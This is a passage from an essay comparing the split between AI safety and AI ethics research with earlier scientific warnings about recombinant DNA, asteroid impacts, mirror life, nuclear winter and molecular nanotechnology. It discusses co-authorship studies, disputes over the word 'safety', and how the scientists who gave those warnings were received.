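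The experiments show that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers worry less about other risks. They provide little evidence about competition for money, staff or ministers' time, which are limited, because participants can rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Lazar and Nelson observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. That is closer to what critics mean by distraction, though a company might have made the same cuts just to save money.

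Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Legislators evidently hadn't forgotten present harms, but nobody knows what they would have done if they had never heard the warnings about extinction.

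Some safety researchers, such as Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argue that people should discuss both kinds of risk. Price agrees and calls the polarisation unnecessary. This advice would be easier to follow if the two groups of researchers respected each other's work.

### How AI safety dismisses AI ethics

People in AI safety have used much the same tactics against AI ethics that mainstream AI researchers once used against AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of dismissing AI ethics work as "non-technical" or as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers have also heard their concerns described as "pet issues" and as arguments about status.

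The better version of this complaint is that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right but doesn't tell an engineer what to change in a model. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this the scoping argument. It applies to some work in AI ethics but clearly not to all of it. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis programs had far higher error rates on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Their study is as technical as most papers in AI safety, and any company could see from it what to fix.

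The two fields have also fought over the word "safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), Yudkowsky said that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. That distinction is reasonable, but he also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. *Nature*'s editors had made a similar attack on his own side's motives.

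Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust-and-safety teams had used a broad definition of AI safety from the beginning, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one trying to narrow it. Albergotti, by contrast, writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" informally for catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Both accounts may be accurate, since people in different places were using the same term.

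### What safety engineers think

Engineers had been using the word "safe" for decades before either group did. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the definition in safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. Under that definition, a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment in the setting where people will use it.

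They argue that AI researchers and governments have stretched this definition of "safety" in two directions, to cover new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder harms, such as a chatbot's effects on its users' mood. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this kind of gradual widening in words for harm "concept creep". "Bullying" widened in a similar way. In the 1970s it meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child, and it now covers shunning a colleague at work and being cruel online.

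To an older discipline, AI ethics and AI safety are both new fields that borrowed the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli don't say whether widening its definition is progress. A wider definition encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and to state which ones they have dealt with. But it also divides researchers into factions, and regulators have little use for a word that covers everything. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

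Extinction would obviously be bad for human health, so it is a little strange to count it as a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. The bigger difference from ordinary safety engineering is probably in the evidence. A safety engineer writes a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nobody can write one for a machine that doesn't exist and has no specified use.

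*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher. It accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism" for proposing to replace established safety assessments with broad tests of what a model can do, even for military systems. The complaint has merit, since a test of general abilities doesn't show that a system will work reliably in one particular job. It is also boundary work by a profession with something to gain, because companies will need safety engineers if AI has to meet engineering standards. A partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, supported Fearnley and Habli's work. Coldicutt draws a similar contrast in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, on the foundation's website, writing that safety is a well-established concept in engineering but still controversial in AI.

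In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose widening the term "AI safety" to cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Their definition would end the argument over whose work counts, although the two groups would still compete for the same grants.

### Measuring the divide

The quarrels are easy to find online, but a few vocal people could be responsible for most of them. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, about 45% used only safety keywords, 46% used only ethics keywords, and the rest used both.

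They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% stayed within one camp. They also found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

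The divide is real, but these figures probably exaggerate it. The study labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so people who write together tend to get the same label even if nobody is avoiding the other group. Researchers in any speciality also write mostly with colleagues in their own, and the study doesn't compare this divide with the one between, say, computer vision and robotics. And 51% of the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword across their papers, which suggests the two groups are not fully separate.

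The finding about bridges is even weaker. In the detailed results, which count authors instead of papers, the best-connected 5% carried 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So almost all of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers across AI, rather than from the quarrel between safety and ethics.

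Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety research, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They took 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety had no dedicated peer-reviewed conference as of 2025, so they gathered the other 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. AI ethics research had concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety research on anticipating what future systems might do. But researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. Some of the differences may come from how the papers were selected, since conference reviewers chose the ethics papers, while the organisations themselves chose much of what went on their websites.

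Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways in which researchers deal with the divide:

| Mode | What researchers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject and stick to technical work | Caricatures of the other side survive |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences but not problems | Each side reinvents the other's ideas |
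| Critical bridging | Map the disagreements and work on shared problems | Some differences can't be bridged |

They recommend the last, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is one attempt at it. The *Nature* editorial and Yudkowsky's guess about his rivals' motives are closer to the first.

Neither study measures what researchers believe. Someone who makes image classifiers more robust counts as a safety researcher in the co-authorship network even if she thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, and someone who studies biased hiring software may also worry about superintelligence. Researchers can also read and admire each other's work without ever writing a paper together. Surveys are better evidence about belief, and they suggest that many researchers share both sets of concerns. If the people who answered the different questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were alike,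 at least 44% of them (86% + 58% − 100%) both worried about false information and gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

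## Earlier warnings that scientists accepted: recombinant DNA, asteroid impacts and mirror life

Disputes about what counts as science don't always stop scientists from accepting a speculative warning. Since the 1970s scientists have acted on warnings about epidemics from genetically engineered bacteria, a large asteroid striking the Earth, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. None of these had occurred in human history when the warnings came.

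### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria can copy the result, called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about this from one of Berg's students and telephoned him to object. Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

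The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that could splice DNA from different sources, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. Time's *DOOMSDAY* said the Academy had "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists".

Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signers included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who were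 doing some of the leading work with the new technique. A division of the Academy's research council endorsed the letter. Fredrickson thinks the endorsement mattered because, without it, a handful of Americans might have seemed to be shutting down a field on impulse.

Other biologists could check the facts behind the concern. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and gut bacteria exchange genes. But nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. Berg and colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium came just over a year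 after the 1973 conference and three years after Pollack's call.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without imposing strict categories of restriction. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. He also promoted "biological containment", the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts and regulators might treat an accident, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning only four or five people voted against a statement that allowed most work to proceed with safeguards and postponed some experiments.

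The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules a day later. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) followed in the spring, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, the guidelines required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

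The feared epidemics never came. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the rules were loosened substantially from the end of 1978. Scientists had accepted a warning about a danger that proved to be small. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, argues that this shouldn't count against Asilomar, because nobody there could have known that then. He was involved in these events, but his argument is sound, because a precaution should be judged by what was known when it was taken.

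A more lasting criticism is that scientists kept the question to themselves. Berg chose the guests. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this research wisely on their own, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, which left little room for the ethics of altering human genes. One of the few non-scientists present writes in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that he brought many of the leaders back 25 years later, and they agreed that the conference had succeeded only because of this narrow agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) adds that the biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against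 biological weapons, wasn't there to explain how an attacker might use the technique.

The public got involved anyway. In 1976 Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory in central Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings on it. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city halted the research for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board asked for stricter precautions than the NIH did. The research stayed, and biotechnology companies later preferred towns with clear rules because they could build there without fearing a sudden public revolt. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world.

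Berg's letter shows that scientists will sometimes act on a danger when they have almost no data about it. People who worried about AI in the 2000s also had almost no data, and in both cases the most informative experiment was potentially the dangerous one. In 1974, however, recombinant DNA research was done in universities, and the NIH could enforce restraint by withholding grants. Companies later came to account for at least 95% of the technology's use. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development was addressed to companies that already had customers, investors and rivals. People in AI safety have studied the precedent. In a report for MIRI, Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, considered commercial involvement and the size of the field among the circumstances of Asilomar.

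### Asteroid impacts

The case for taking asteroids seriously began in June 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published "Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" in *Science*. They had measured iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. The clay held about 30 times the usual amount in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They concluded that an asteroid had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight and stop plants from growing.

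Other scientists could work through the estimate of the asteroid's size by hand. Its mass is roughly *sA*/*f*, where *s* is the extra iridium in each square centimetre of the layer (about 8 billionths of a gram), *A* is the surface area of the Earth (about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and *f* is the share of iridium in a typical meteorite (about half a part per million). This gives about 80 billion tonnes. The Alvarez team assumed that only about a fifth of the material spread around the world, which raises the estimate to about 400 billion tonnes, the mass of a rock about 7 kilometres across. Their four methods together gave a diameter of 10 kilometres, plus or minus 4.

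Luis Alvarez had won a Nobel Prize for particle physics, but it gave him little credibility with palaeontologists. Many of them thought the fossils showed a gradual decline, and they resented a physicist who told them otherwise. He made things worse by telling the *New York Times* that they were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. Better evidence settled most of the argument. In 1984 geologists reported quartz grains from the same layer with the kind of damage a violent shock leaves, and in 1991 a team identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico. In a 2010 review in *Science*, 41 researchers concluded that this impact had triggered the extinction. A minority still blame volcanic eruptions in India.

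The risk of another impact soon was a separate question. NASA held a workshop on it in 1981 but never formally published the report. Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist who had helped prove that a famous crater in Arizona came from a meteorite, led the workshop. Clark Chapman and David Morrison, two planetary scientists who worked on the hazard, have described a "giggle factor" that made it hard for officials and colleagues to discuss the subject with a straight face.

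In 1990 Congress told NASA to study the risk of asteroid impacts, and in 1992 a committee led by Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would find most asteroids more than a kilometre across. Congress didn't pay for the telescopes. The survey's name came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which is unlikely to have reduced the ridicule the subject already faced. A companion workshop on how to deflect an asteroid drew designers of nuclear weapons, who had just lost their main job with the end of the Cold War, and some astronomers worried about how this would look.

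Chapman and Morrison's best response to ridicule was to calculate a person's risk of dying in an impact. They started from an estimate that an impact killing perhaps a quarter of humanity happens about every 500,000 years. That makes a person's chance of dying this way ¼ × 1/500,000, or 1 in 2 million, in any one year, and about 1 in 27,000 over a 75-year lifetime. They pointed out that this was similar to an American's risk of dying in a plane crash. The fraction killed was largely a guess, but the frequency was based on astronomers' counts of asteroids and geologists' counts of craters on the Moon.

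In July 1994, six months after Chapman and Morrison had set out their case in *Nature*, more than 20 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier, so telescopes all over the world were pointed at the planet. The impacts left dark scars, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see from their gardens. The same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a search for large asteroids.

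The collision made an impact on the Earth much easier to imagine and harder to laugh at, though it barely changed the calculated risk. Two Hollywood films about impacts in 1998 probably also helped the public take the risk seriously. That year NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It met the goal a little late, around 2011, and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which cut the time it takes to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

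Early impact researchers and early AI safety researchers both described a catastrophe that most people knew from science fiction, and both had to persuade colleagues who were embarrassed by the subject. But astronomers could calculate the asteroid hazard and find mistakes in the calculation. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might hit it. Within about a day other astronomers had worked out that the chance of an impact was practically zero. Nobody can check Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI in that way.

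### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things use right-handed DNA and build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Nobody yet knows how to make one. Because immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria all depend on the shapes of ordinary molecules, the fear is that a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and spread through people, animals and crops.

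In his *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) to a workshop on mirror life, James Smith quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that such life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone who wanted to make it should consider this first. The letter had little effect. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Stephen Ornes of *MIT Technology Review* that the argument had been almost purely theoretical 20 years earlier because the technology was so far off. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

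That same year, Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety, began supporting biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Someone on the foundation's biosecurity team had suggested looking into mirror life. Ornes writes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the more Esvelt learned about immunology and microbial growth, the more worried he became. He knew he wasn't an expert in all the relevant fields, so he started asking people who were. In February 2022 he explained the problem to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled by what he heard.

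The warning about mirror life became public in December 2024, when *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024). Like Bengio and Hinton's article on AI that May, it appeared in the journal's policy section and reported no new experiment. Its 38 authors came from ten countries and from fields such as immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology. Two of them, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, had won Nobel Prizes.

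Several of them were arguing against their own research. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell, and two others came from the universities that held the 2019 grants. Synthetic biologists from the group described themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom in an essay for The Scientist, *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, and wrote that "calling for a ban is not something that we do often or lightly". Like Coxon, they were speaking against their own interest, but they gave up fairly little, because the promising medical uses involve mirror molecules, which tend to last longer in the body, and chemists can already make many of those without a living mirror cell.

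A technical report of about 300 pages came out on the same day as the short article. It covers how someone might build mirror bacteria, how the bacteria might infect humans, animals and plants, and what could be done to stop them. Mirror bacteria can't be tested because none exist, but the report divides the question into parts that specialists already know how to judge. An immunologist can ask whether the immune system would recognise a mirror protein, and an ecologist can ask what a mirror bacterium would eat. The group also considered defences, such as mirror viruses that would attack mirror bacteria, but John Glass, one of its members, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they hadn't found any they thought would be good enough.

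Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted that it made sense to raise the alarm so early. He thought mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and survive poorly. Their food supply is a good reason for doubt, because many of the nutrients that bacteria eat are themselves left- or right-handed, and mirror bacteria might be unable to use them. Mirror bacteria that live on simple molecules without handedness would not have this problem, and they worry people most.

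The National Academies held a workshop on the question in September 2025, at the request of a fund that some of the article's authors advise. Participants raised an objection that people also make about AI risk, that "significant evidence to inform threat assessments is lacking". According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), they disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. They suggested experiments that could narrow the disagreement without creating anything dangerous, such as testing the response to individual mirror proteins. Ellington, who doubted the size of the danger, also attended and suggested that a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, might be a sensible place to stop.

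In September 2025 Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Nearly 100 scientists, ethicists and policymakers had met in Paris that June to discuss what to do next. The United Nations' scientific advisory board has since warned that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away. In November 2026 a British team proposed a way to detect it using fluorescent probes and the direction in which their light twists. The team hadn't yet run any tests, Nield (2026) notes in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. In their paper, the researchers call mirror life a "low-likelihood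 but high-severity" threat.

Scientists accepted the warning about mirror life 32 years after the first letter in *Science*, but less than a year after the second. By 2024 chemists had made mirror versions of some of the enzymes that copy genetic material, so the danger was no longer purely theoretical. The second warning also came from better messengers, who had spent years checking it with the relevant specialists before they published.

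Mirror life had some of the same disadvantages as AI risk. It was a hypothetical threat to human survival, it sounded like science fiction, and Open Philanthropy's money had helped start the research. Biologists took it seriously anyway. This suggests that AI safety's funders and its talk of extinction weren't enough by themselves to put scientists off, although many biologists may not have known where the money came from.

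The people who might have built mirror life could also agree not to. If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *q* of breaking such an agreement, it holds with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To use invented figures, an agreement among ten groups that each have a 1% chance of breaking it would hold about 90% of the time. The leading AI companies are also few, so the number of groups alone doesn't explain why they haven't stopped. But if five companies each had a 50% chance of breaking a pause, it would hold only about 3% of the time. A mirror bacterium has no customers, and James Smith told 80,000 Hours that estimates of the cost of making one run from $500 million to $1 billion. If that changes, the restraint may not last. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he can imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe and asking everyone to trust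 it.

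## Earlier warnings that cost their authors standing: nuclear winter and molecular nanotechnology

Most of the scientists who warned about recombinant DNA, asteroids and mirror life kept their colleagues' respect, but two other warnings damaged the standing of the people who gave them. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told Americans that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could freeze much of the planet, and some scientists thought less of him for how he delivered the warning. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves and might destroy all life if they got loose. He called the technology nanotechnology, and within 20 years the chemists and physicists who had taken over the word had shut him out of the field.

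### Smoke, dust and cold

Sagan's work on nuclear winter grew out of research on volcanoes. In the magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explained that he and two NASA scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, had calculated how much the Earth should cool after a large eruption throws dust into the upper atmosphere. Their answer, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then joined Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and Thomas Ackerman to study how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that fires in a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke, so the team included smoke as well as dust.

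Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light levels fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise" but judged that the most probable effects were serious. They also thought 100 megatons, under 1% of the world's arsenals, might be enough to cause serious effects if the bombs fell on cities.

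How much sunlight would reach the ground after a nuclear war depends heavily on the smoke. If fires put *M* grams of smoke over an area of *A* square metres, and each gram absorbs as much light as a black disc of *k* square metres, the smoke's optical depth is τ = *kM*/*A*. The share of overhead sunlight that gets through is about exp(−τ). For example, 150 million tonnes of smoke over the northern hemisphere, with *k* at 4, gives an optical depth of about 2.4 and lets through roughly 10% of the light. If rain washes out half the smoke, about 31% gets through. Nobody in 1983 knew how much of a burning city would turn into smoke, how black the smoke would be, or how much of it rain would remove.

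The model was also very simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air without winds, seasons or the oceans' stored heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that in a three-dimensional model with all of these, summer temperatures over northern land fell by about 10 °C. They compared this to autumn instead of winter, and thought the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable. Even in a "nuclear autumn", though, a drop of 10 °C in July would ruin most of the harvest, and Thompson and Schneider still took the danger of famine seriously. Sagan's team lowered its own estimates in 1990, to an average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C in the northern mid-latitudes.

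### Sagan's campaign

Sagan's article in *Parade* appeared on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the one in *Science*. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. On 31 October, Sagan told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his story were only a ghost story for Halloween, according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, describes the publicity effort behind the conference and quotes a guess that the timing helped because journalists back from the American invasion of Grenada had run out of news.

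Publishing in *Parade* first was less of a problem than it looks, because about 100 scientists had already discussed a draft at a closed meeting that April. But a physicist who read the magazine article and wanted to check the calculation had to wait until the paper came out around Christmas.

Sagan's advice on policy is harder to defend. Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size, so that no war could set off a climatic catastrophe, and cited the *Science* papers as "in press". His proposal depended on a rough threshold below which the climate would be safe, which was one of the least certain parts of the work. Officials could also accept the science and draw the opposite conclusion. In 1985 the defence official Richard Perle argued that an effective deterrent was the best protection against nuclear winter (Los Angeles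 Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*). He also rejected Sagan's idea of a joint study with Soviet scientists, who he said tainted their findings with politics.

Sagan made his most damaging mistake in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and he warned on television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were fine. Sagan later listed the warning among his own errors.

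### The Academy vote

In 1992 the members of the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect Sagan. There is little evidence that this was a punishment for nuclear winter, as people sometimes claim. The Academy keeps its deliberations confidential, so what outsiders know comes from members who talked to his biographers, Keay Davidson and William Poundstone. The objections they reported were mostly about his fame and whether his research was important enough. In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, which it would be unlikely to give someone it considered a disgrace.

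Doubts about Sagan also began long before nuclear winter. Harvard had refused him tenure in 1968, and early in his career he got more encouragement from biologists than from astronomers, according to a 2007 profile in Skeptical Inquirer. Nuclear winter probably added to a reputation he already had. His co-authors don't seem to have suffered for publishing the same model, and one of them, Turco, won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986.

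The hypothesis also recovered. Sagan and Turco (1993), in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*, still called for massive cuts in nuclear arsenals, and from 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others returned to the question with modern climate models. In these models, sunlight heated the black smoke and lifted it into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the planet cooled by an average of 7 to 8 °C, and the cold lasted for years instead of weeks. In 2022, a team including Robock and Toon estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger.

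Those results still depend on how much smoke rises. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to change the global climate much. But satellite data showed smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 heating up and climbing much as the models predicted. So Sagan's critics were right that he was too confident in his first numbers, but the "nuclear autumn" estimate didn't settle the question either.

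### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", hypothetical devices that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He thought they would bring clean factories, very long lives and colonies in space. He also calculated that if each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of raw materials long before then. But machines that could use ordinary plants and soil would have plenty of material, and the prospect of them multiplying unchecked became known as "grey goo".

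Anyone can check the doubling, but doing so doesn't establish whether the first assembler is possible. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same structure, since the growth follows fairly easily once a reader accepts that the first machine could be built.

Drexler had some credentials. He published on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, received a doctorate from MIT in 1991, and published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. But most people first encountered the popular version of his ideas. When a magazine printed a technical critique by the journalist Garfinkel (1990), its introduction said that people debating the technology in public had assumed it was inevitable and had never asked whether it could work. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian Patrick McCray (2005) quotes a critic who suggested calling it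 "nanoreligion".

### How scientists took over the word

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced what happened next using interviews with 16 people, newsletters from Drexler's Foresight Institute, transcripts of congressional hearings, 262 items from *Science* and 327 newspaper stories. In the 1980s most scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction. But the word was exciting, and scientists began to use it for any research on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, which included a good deal of existing work in chemistry and physics.

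Physical scientists also had a practical reason to embrace nanotechnology. In the late 1990s Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics and chemistry stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about physical science again. Scientists borrowed Drexler's promises of a revolution to create that excitement, and one physicist admitted that his colleagues' hype had gone "way beyond Drexler". *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) likewise argues that speculative claims helped legitimize the field.

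President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. In April, Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, warning that self-copying machines could destroy whole ecosystems. He wanted research to stop, and because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems, people couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Supporters of the initiative feared a public revolt like the one against genetically modified food. McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced Congress, which went on to give the initiative $465 million for its first year, 72% more than the government had been spending. Scientists did respond to the essay, however. The biophysicist Steven Block said that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

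### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped form of carbon, was the initiative's most prominent scientific supporter. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction, but that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered with an open letter. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it in December 2003 with the three replies that followed, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

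Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without them, and that his machines would also bring whole molecules together instead of gripping single atoms. Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that does so can make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had in mind that was as precise as an enzyme's but needed no water.

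Drexler replied that the right model was a factory. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as liquids do in ordinary chemistry, and holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction also requires many other atoms to move in just the right way at the same time. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work.

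Smalley then changed the subject and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, and nearly half of the best essays they wrote for his visit assumed that self-copying robots were possible.

Drexler had the stronger argument in the first exchange, because his proposal didn't use the fingers Smalley objected to. Smalley's later point was a good one, and Drexler answered it with calculations and a list of promising research, but no working example. Sympathetic readers still thought Drexler had won. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him since *Nanosystems*. That was too generous, because a proposal can survive criticism for years if nobody tries to build it. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that no one could yet reliably predict what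 such systems could do, and recommended experiments. According to a later piece in The New Atlantis, the federal programme never funded them.

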